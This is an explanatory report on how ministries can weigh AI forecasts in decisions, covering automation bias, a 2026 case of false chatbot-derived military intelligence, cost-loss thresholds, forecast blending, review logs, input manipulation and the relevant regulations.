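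The trial showed signs of this convergence. On all six questions, errors varied less among people with either GPT-4 assistant than in the control group. On the question about the number of flights, errors among users of the biased assistant varied only a tenth as much as in the control group. Some of this reduction reflects fewer absurd answers, which is a benefit. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that assistance did not consistently harm group accuracy, but six questions are too few to establish whether it does.

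Spiro points out that an AI system differs from the usual sources of group influence because many people consult it in private. In a meeting, a manager can see that everyone is following the most senior analyst. If five analysts each consult the same AI forecaster privately, she sees five similar estimates and may mistake them for independent agreement.

Combining people with AI works better when the people contribute something the AI does not. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes prediction markets on whether published scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. Overall, markets with both human and AI traders did at least as well as markets with only one kind. There were few studies to bet on, though, and in several markets a fair number of the people never traded.

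According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Abels and Lenaerts (2025) found that groups of 2 to 16 members that included both people and language models did better than groups of only people or only models. Individual people were less accurate than the models, but their answers were more diverse.

No large trial appears to have repeated the 2023 experiment with a current AI forecaster that searches the web. *Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of people who build forecasting bots, calls for research on how users engage with AI forecasts and come to trust them. Today's systems give much better advice than GPT-4 Turbo did, so they should improve individual forecasts more, but they also give analysts a better reason to copy their forecasts.

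### Automation bias in national security

A foreign ministry's staff may handle AI advice differently from online volunteers. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system.

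Knowledge of AI affected how much people trusted it. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, while those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore leave officials more inclined to over-rely on AI than before. Trust also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the description of the adviser made it sound competent.

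Soldiers may be less likely than the general public to trust AI too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy had a more realistic view of AI than the public and were less prone to automation bias. The paper credits training in decision making and in AI, though people who choose a military academy may also differ from the public in other ways. It also warns that automation bias in individuals is only one of the risks of military AI. Decisions higher up the organisation can cause accidents even if every operator is careful.

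### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship. The report was false, and its central claim came from a chatbot, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September.

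This case shows how an unchecked output can gain authority as people pass it on. The output was a false factual finding rather than a forecast, so the case isn't evidence of how accurately AI systems predict events.

TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* reports that an analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific about the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to write an intelligence report based on that answer, and the report put the military on high alert.

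| Step | What the next person saw | What she could no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers | A confident statement about the cargo | How the chatbot got from the manifest to nuclear components |
| AI helps write the report | An intelligence report | The original question and answer |
| The report circulates | A warning that other commands were taking seriously | How little evidence lay behind it |
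| Forces prepare to board | An operation under way | That everything rested on one unchecked answer |

The last column is an inference from the published accounts, but the way the error was discovered supports it. Officials learned that AI had helped produce the report only when they examined it more closely. By then, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says that an analyst at a special operations command made the discovery. One source told CNN that the report had "almost started a war".

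Much remains unknown, including what the ship was carrying and whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the story rests on four anonymous sources. Officials told CNN that the military had run into other AI errors. Analysts were reportedly under growing pressure to use AI to send out reports faster, and different parts of the government were using different tools under different safety standards.

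The case also suggests a limit to the encouraging result from the military academy. A well-trained officer may be properly suspicious of a chatbot's answer, but she cannot apply that suspicion to a report if she doesn't know that AI wrote it.

A forecast could gain authority in the same way. Suppose a desk officer writes, "The AI forecaster gives an 8% chance of civil war, but nobody has tested it on questions like this." Her manager's summary says, "AI analysis puts the risk at 8%", and the minister's briefing says, "War is unlikely". If the minister repeats this in public, the AI forecaster may find the statement in its next search and treat it as new evidence.

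In the ship's case, someone could expose the error by going back to the source, but nobody can check the 8% forecast until the year is over. The desk officer should therefore send the system's original output along with the number, including its date and the warning about testing, so that later readers can see what the claim is based on.

### Reasons that raise trust without raising accuracy

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an AI system's explanations help people spot its mistakes. The system was about as accurate as its users, and the tasks included judging whether reviews were positive and answering law-school admission questions. Working with the AI made people more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

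People could work out the right answers to those tasks themselves. They are even less likely to notice when a convincing argument for a forecast leads to the wrong probability.

Explanations are still worth reading for the facts in them. In the Bright Line Watch comparison, they showed when a system treated an event as having already happened. An official can check whether and when a cited mutiny took place, and whether the source exists. She should adjust her trust according to what she finds, and give no credit for how well the explanation reads.

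### What a user can do

The simplest precaution is for the official to write down her own estimate before seeing the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people, who chose substitute ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. In one version, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's recommendation. In another, they had to wait for it, and in a third, they saw it only if they asked. As a group, these versions reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the recommendation and an explanation.

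People gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most, so a ministry can expect complaints. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, who may need the help least.

Recording an estimate first also lets the official measure how far the AI moved her:

share of the way moved = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI forecast − first estimate)

If a decision maker first estimates a 20% probability, sees the AI's 8% and settles on 11%, she has moved (11 − 20) / (8 − 20), or 75% of the way to the AI's forecast. Whether that is too far depends on how accurate the AI has been compared with her. If she doesn't record her estimate before seeing the AI's, she may believe she would have said 11% anyway.

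*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses the same sequence in an experiment where participants play city managers. They make a forecast, see advice from an AI or a human expert, and then make a final forecast. In one part, the advice appears automatically. In another, participants have to enter a code within a time limit to get advice from a personal AI. This separates people's willingness to seek advice from their tendency to follow whatever advice appears on the screen.

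Written first estimates also preserve the diversity of views in a group. In the refugee example, the ministry would still have the five independent estimates and could see that the assistant had moved the median from 21,000 to 28,000. But some officials will defend their first number because they have committed to it in writing, so the ministry should make it easy for them to change their minds.

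Delaying the AI's answer works on the same principle, by giving people time to think first. The experiment with meals tested only a short wait. There is no good evidence on whether a day's delay would help a political analyst more, and a delay could do harm in a fast-moving crisis. A delay is probably most useful when it gives the official time to finish her own estimate.

Showing the base rate next to the AI forecast makes sense, but the evidence for it is only indirect. Schoenegger and colleagues describe an earlier method, Human Forest, which let people choose comparable past cases and look up how often an event had happened among them. Forecasters who used it beat statistical models. However, the method did not involve language models, and no trial appears to have tested showing the two numbers side by side. Still, anyone who saw the previous December's refugee arrivals would probably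 have questioned a forecast that was 471% too high.

Stating the system's tested record gives the official a reason to trust it other than its prose. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that people's trust in a model is affected by both its stated accuracy and how accurate it seems when they use it. An official who has seen three good forecasts may therefore pay less attention to a poor record over 300. The stated record also has to cover the kind of question being asked. "Beats the base rate on riots within three months, with no tested record on civil war" would be useful next to the 8%, while "matches superforecasters" could mislead.

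The official can also ask for the opposing case, such as the strongest argument that the risk is 25%. In the study of debate, some discussion groups saw arguments from two language models as they entered the chat, each arguing for one of two rival statements. Human participants corrected their judgments through debate, while weaker AI models did not. But the groups saw both sides' arguments at once, so the design cannot separate the effect of hearing the opposing case from that of hearing more arguments.

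A language model will usually produce an opposing case on request, however weak the evidence for it, so the official shouldn't raise her estimate just because the model can give a good argument for 25%. She should look for a claim she can check, such as one that soldiers have gone unpaid since March.

### The cost of trusting too little

All these precautions slow people down, and some make them more attached to their own views. These drawbacks are acceptable if the system is untested, but if it forecasts better than people do, ignoring it also does harm.

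In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. The ministry's most experienced analysts may therefore be the most likely to dismiss a good AI forecast.

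Overriding a useful forecast can do a lot of harm. In the earlier example of 100 fragile countries, sending 20 mediation missions to the countries that the useful forecaster rated at 30% reached 6 of the 8 wars. Suppose analysts replace ten of those countries with ten others, and their choices are no better than chance. On average, the ten remaining countries will have 3 wars and the ten replacements will have 0.25, so the ministry will reach 3.25 wars instead of 6, even if the analysts had a sensible explanation for each replacement.

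Professionals can fail to benefit from good advice even when they try to use it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) found that giving radiologists an AI system's predictions did not reliably improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same scan. An analyst who has read the same news reports as an AI forecaster can make the same mistake and become too confident when the forecast matches their own view.

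Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess, where for about a decade a person and a computer together could outplay either alone. Then computers became so strong that the person added little. AI forecasters may be approaching that point on short-range public questions, and an official who always adjusts the AI's forecasts on such questions could make them worse. She can contribute more to forecasts about a neglected country, especially if she has information that the system cannot find online.

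How much to trust a forecast also depends on the alternative. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) points out that a randomised trial may be the best evidence on a policy, but decision makers often have no trial to consult. In that case an AI forecast only has to be better than the human judgment they would otherwise use. An official who rejects the AI's estimate of 8% because nobody has tested the AI on civil wars should also ask whether her own judgment, which gave 20%, has been tested.

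In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even if only slightly, and that their forecasts became more accurate as a result. The ministry could let its analysts move the AI forecaster's probability by up to two percentage points on a type of question where the AI has beaten them. An analyst who distrusts the 8% could make it 10%, which would add little error if she were wrong and might stop her from ignoring the system.

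## Setting how far a forecast may move a decision

Raising the AI's forecast from 8% to 10% changes the ministry's decision only if some action becomes worthwhile between those two figures. The ministry therefore needs to know at what probability it should act before it can say how much the forecast matters.

### The cost-loss threshold

Suppose the ministry can move its staff and equipment out of a border region for $1 million. If it leaves them there and civil war breaks out, it will lose $20 million that the move would have saved.

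Moving costs $1 million whether or not war comes. Staying costs $20 million if war comes and nothing if it doesn't, so the average cost of staying is $20 million times the probability of war, p. If C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would avert, acting is cheaper on average when

C < p × L, which means p > C / L

Here C / L is 1/20, so the ministry should move its staff if the probability of war is above 5%. L includes only the loss that moving would prevent, so if moving saved half of the $20 million, the threshold would be 10%.

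The rule must change when the action affects the risk, because the decision then requires a causal forecast of how much the action would change that risk. Mediation that lowers the chance of war from 8% to 5% reduces the expected loss by 3% of the cost of war, so a $1 million mission is worthwhile only if war would cost more than about $33 million.

In the staff example, the base rate for comparable countries is 4% and the AI forecast is 8%. The base rate alone says stay, and the AI forecast alone says move. The ministry can blend the two with a reliance weight, just as it can blend an AI forecast with a market price:

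| Reliance weight | Blended probability | Average loss from staying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | $0.80 million | Stay |
| 0.2 | 4.8% | $0.96 million | Stay |
| 0.25 | 5% | $1.00 million | Either |
| 0.5 | 6% | $1.20 million | Move |
| 1 | 8% | $1.60 million | Move |

The decision turns at a weight of

(threshold − base rate) / (AI forecast − base rate) = (5 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.25

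So the ministry only needs to know whether the right weight is above 0.25, and it doesn't have to choose between, say, 0.4 and 0.9. If the AI's forecast had been 4.5%, even a weight of 1 would not justify moving. If it had been 25%, a weight of 0.05 would be enough, so a system that exaggerates can change decisions even when officials give it very little weight.

A wrong decision costs little when the true risk is near the threshold. Moving when the risk is 4.8% wastes $40,000 on average, while staying when it is 8% costs an extra $600,000.

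A low threshold also produces many false alarms. If the ministry moves its staff whenever the risk is 6%, and the forecasts are well calibrated, 94 of every 100 moves will prove unnecessary. Staff may then start ignoring the order. Roulston and Smith (2004) modeled this problem for weather warnings by letting compliance depend on the false alarm rate, and found that a warning threshold higher than C / L can make the forecasts more valuable.

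The ministry may also be able to wait. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) extends the cost-loss rule to cases where a better forecast is on its way. Suppose the blend is 6% today, and next month's forecast has a one-in-three chance of being 14% and a two-in-three chance of being 2%. Moving next month would cost $1.3 million. If the ministry waits and moves only on a forecast of 14%, its average cost is

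1/3 × $1.3 million + 2/3 × 2% × $20 million = $0.7 million

That is less than the $1 million cost of moving now. Waiting remains cheaper as long as a late move costs less than $2.2 million, assuming war can't break out during the month.

### Setting the weight from test results

The ministry can estimate the weight from resolved questions, as it would when combining a forecast with a market price, but the estimate can be very imprecise. Alur and colleagues fitted weights for the Bridgewater system against market prices. On 322 busy markets, the AI's weight was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.47. The blend had a Brier score of 0.106, better than the price or the AI forecast alone. But a ministry whose decision would change at a weight of 0.25 couldn't tell from this result whether to act, because the interval includes weights on both sides of 0.25.

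On 76 easier market questions, the weight was 0.87 (interval 0.42 to 1.00), and the blend did slightly worse than the AI forecast alone.

Forecasts from other systems warrant much less weight. Tao and colleagues tested four models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 144 market questions. Even a blend of model forecasts and market prices that gave the market more weight did worse than the market price alone. Each model made single forecasts from a fixed set of search results, whereas the Bridgewater system ran its own searches and pooled ten forecasts. Decision makers therefore shouldn't apply a weight measured for one system to another, even if both use leading models.

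The weight also depends on what the other forecast already contains. In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, language models improved the Brier score by about 0.005 on one crowd forecasting platform, but by only 0.0004 on Polymarket, where the gain could have been chance. They added almost nothing to statistical forecasts of share prices.

How far a forecast may move a decision also depends on whether the system can find the decisive information. Tao and colleagues' models nearly matched the market on ordinary sports bets, and almost all of their shortfall came from other questions, such as album sales. For one album, the searches found projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. The useful signals were in sales data that the searches couldn't reach. The ministry should give an AI forecast less weight when the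 best evidence is in embassy cables that the system can't read.

With few resolved questions of one type, the ministry can't trust the weight estimated from them alone. Tiwari and colleagues pull it toward the weight for all questions:

weight = n / (n + 50) × weight for this type + 50 / (n + 50) × overall weight

Here n is the number of resolved questions of that type. Their method also gives the language models no weight until 150 questions across all types have resolved.

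This makes sense if the types are similar, but good results on elections are weak evidence of accuracy on civil wars. For civil wars, the ministry could move the weight toward zero instead. Suppose it estimates a weight of 0.6 for conflict and 0.3 overall from its results.

| Resolved conflict questions | Weight pulled toward 0.3 | Blend | Weight pulled toward 0 | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 5.2% | 0 | 4.0% |
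| 25 | 0.40 | 5.6% | 0.20 | 4.8% |
| 50 | 0.45 | 5.8% | 0.30 | 5.2% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 6.0% | 0.40 | 5.6% |

With 25 questions, the ministry moves its staff under only one of the two methods. Even the cautious version may give forecasts of rare events too much influence, because 100 questions with a 4% base rate will include only about four wars. The ministry should use a number larger than 50 in the formula for such questions.

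### Combining AI, human and statistical forecasts

When the ministry averages several forecasts with equal weights, its squared error follows an exact rule:

error of the average = average error − spread of the forecasts

The spread is the average squared distance between the forecasts and their average. Suppose two forecasts give war a 10% and a 30% chance, and no war comes. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05. The spread is 0.01, and subtracting it from 0.05 gives 0.04, the score of the averaged forecast of 20%. The averaged forecast can never score worse than the individual forecasts do on average, but here it scored worse than the 10% forecast.

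Adding weak forecasters can make a group worse. After the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus tested bot teams of different sizes. Teams of the best two to ten bots scored around −2 against the professionals, compared with −4.51 for the top bot alone. Teams of thirty or more did clearly worse than teams of ten. A team of four did best, but the differences among the smaller teams could easily be noise. A ministry can probably get most of the benefit by adding one or two good systems to its first.

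Choosing systems that disagree may help. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a model trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other.

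The researchers work for Mantic, a forecasting company, and chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, so the gain is probably overstated. In Metaculus' survey of bot makers, combining several models had no clear relationship with accuracy. But the survey didn't measure how much the models' errors differed, so it is only weak evidence against choosing models for diversity.

Combining a model's forecasts with a person's doesn't always make them more accurate. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared people's forecasts of which business ventures would do well with those of 20 language models. Averaging the best person's forecasts with the best model's gave less accurate rankings than the model's alone. But the study identified the best model after seeing the results, and a ministry has to choose a model before it knows them.

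An average of AI forecasts is a poor substitute for a good market. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* notes that groups of models have matched panels of people who each forecast once, but traders in a market can specialise and react to each other and to news.

Weights learned from past results can improve on a simple average. Tiwari and colleagues compared several methods on the same 4,974 questions.

| Method | Brier score |
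|---|---|
| Language models only, with fitted weights | 0.0873 |
| Outside forecast only, recalibrated | 0.0757 |
| Both, with the same weights for every source | 0.0743 |
| Both, with separate weights for each source | 0.0732 |
| Both, combined by a more complex machine-learning method | 0.0730 |

The difference between the last two methods wasn't significant, so the ministry can use separate weights, which its officials can check by hand.

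Decision makers who blend several forecasts with a base rate should estimate all the weights together. Suppose the AI forecaster and the analysts read the same news and both forecast 8%. Each might get a weight of 0.4 when tested separately against the 4% base rate. If their forecasts are always identical, their weights should total 0.4, which gives a blend of 5.6%. Giving each of them 0.4 would count the news twice and raise the blend to 7.2%.

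### Keeping the rule honest

The ministry should set the weight and the threshold before it asks for the forecast. Otherwise, an official who has seen the AI's 8% can pick a weight of 0.2 to justify keeping the staff there, or 0.3 to justify withdrawing them. The ministry should also complete a log entry like this one before it makes the decision, and prevent later edits.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
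| Question and source | Will there be 1,000 battle deaths by 31 December 2027, according to a named database? |
| Date and system | 5 January 2027; model version, search service and settings |
| Forecasts | Base rate 4%; AI 8%, or 20% before the supplier's final correction |
| Weight and blend | 0.3; 5.2% |
| Threshold | 5% |
| Decision | Move staff on 8 January |

The ministry should score the log on fixed dates, such as the first week of each quarter. If it reviews the system only after a striking success or failure, it will misjudge the system's accuracy. The review should cover every resolved forecast, including those that led to no action.

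An AI forecaster needs a new test whenever its model, search service or settings change. Metaculus ran GPT-5.1 with the same prompt at two levels of reasoning effort. The model averaged 11.3 points at the high level and 4.6 at the standard level, and the higher level scored better in all eight such comparisons across different models. A supplier could save money by lowering this setting without changing the product's name.

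Evidence is mixed on how much the choice of search service matters. Most of the large effect that Tao and colleagues measured came from one poor service, and Metaculus found that none of the services it tested was clearly best. The ministry can't know in advance whether a change will matter, so its contract should require notice of every change.

The ministry can then run the old and new versions on the same open questions. If their forecasts differ widely, it will know immediately that the old version's record is a poor guide to the new one. It should give the new version's forecasts less weight until enough questions have resolved to judge them.

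One named official should be responsible for the log, the reviews and the weight given to forecasts. That official needs the authority to set the weight to zero without permission from the department that bought the system.

Before it starts using the system, the ministry should also write down when it would withdraw it. A short run of poor results is a bad reason to do so, because even over 50 questions a good forecaster can score worse than a weaker one by luck. After a poor quarter, the ministry could instead give the system less weight, then withdraw it if the blend remains worse than the base rate over a longer period set in advance.

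Some failures, such as an unannounced model change or a forecast based on an invented source, justify suspending the AI forecaster immediately, whatever its scores. These grounds for suspension matter most for rare events, because the scores will take decades to become informative. The ministry's analysts should also keep making their own forecasts, so that it has something to fall back on.

### Planted news and manipulated prices

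Someone who wants the ministry's staff to stay could try to influence what the AI forecaster reads. If the AI forecast has a weight of 0.5, lowering it from 8% to 6% brings the blend down to the 5% threshold. A few false reports of progress in peace talks might be enough to lower the forecast that much.

Tao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of this risk. Between 92% and 95% of the items that their models cited had first appeared in the most recent search. New information is often the most useful, but people have had the least time to expose it if it is false. The models could also get dates wrong, as when Claude Sonnet 5 mistook undated pages about a 2018 victory for news of an upcoming match. The study didn't include planted stories, so it doesn't measure how often they would succeed.

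Thinly traded prediction markets are another target, because a small bet can move their prices a long way. Developers have reason to let their systems read these prices. In Metaculus' survey, bots that checked similar questions or markets tended to score higher, although the link wasn't statistically significant after correction.

Suppose the ministry blends the AI forecast with a market price instead of a base rate. A trader pushes the price from 4% to 12%, and the AI forecast, which uses the price as an input, also moves to 12%. The blend is then 12% whatever the reliance weight, because the trader has moved both numbers.

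The ministry can rerun the system without market prices and without the last two days of news. If the forecast changes enough to cross the threshold, an official should find the report that caused the change and look for independent confirmation before acting. The ministry can also use a weekly average of market prices and ignore markets with little trading. These checks will sometimes delay a response to a real warning, so the ministry should decide beforehand how long it can safely wait.

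The damage is greater when many institutions rely on the same model. Suppose each of five aid agencies has a 10% chance of missing a coming famine. If their errors are independent, all five will miss one famine in 100,000, but if they all follow the same forecast, they will all miss one in ten. A single planted story could then also mislead all of them.

Buying from different suppliers may not solve this, because Aitchison and colleagues found that most of the leading models they tested made very similar forecasts. Agencies working in the same country could tell each other which models they use, and at least one could keep a forecast that doesn't depend on AI.

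### Legal and professional rules in 2026

Few existing rules deal directly with AI forecasts of wars or economies. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret or override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

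These duties don't apply yet to most high-risk uses. According to Mills (2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*), a new regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the human oversight requirement unchanged. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the wider reform more cosmetic than real and says the EU mainly gained time (2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

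The European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists high-risk uses that mostly involve decisions about individuals, such as hiring, marking exams and credit scoring. A forecast that a particular person will default on a loan can therefore fall under Article 14, while a forecast of inflation or civil war normally doesn't. The Act also bans some predictions of whether an individual will commit a crime and exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

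A ministry could still bring a general forecaster under these rules by using it to help decide who receives a public benefit. According to Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026), organisations that repurpose another company's system for a high-risk use take on the legal duties of a provider.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, a 2015 professional standard for US intelligence agencies, applies to forecasts. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. An analyst who followed it in the case of the Chinese ship would have had to explain how she knew what the cargo was.

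The directive also defines probability words. "Almost no chance" means 1% to 5%, and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. The ministry's base rate and the AI forecast would therefore get different labels, but a minister who read "very unlikely" might not realise that the risk was high enough to justify moving staff. The directive covers forecasts in intelligence reports, but it includes no guidance on how to test an AI forecaster or how much weight to give it.

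Banks have the most relevant guidance on testing, but it excludes these systems. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the new guidance covers development, validation, monitoring, governance and products from outside suppliers. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable requirements, and banks won't face supervisory criticism for not following it.

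The guidance covers statistical and economic models that turn data into numerical estimates, so it can apply to a model of loan defaults or interest rates. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. If a bank replaced its statistical model with an AI forecaster built on a language model, the guidance would no longer apply, even though the bank might understand the new system less well. The regulators said they would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI. A bank can choose to use the same validation and monitoring for an AI forecaster as for the model it replaces.
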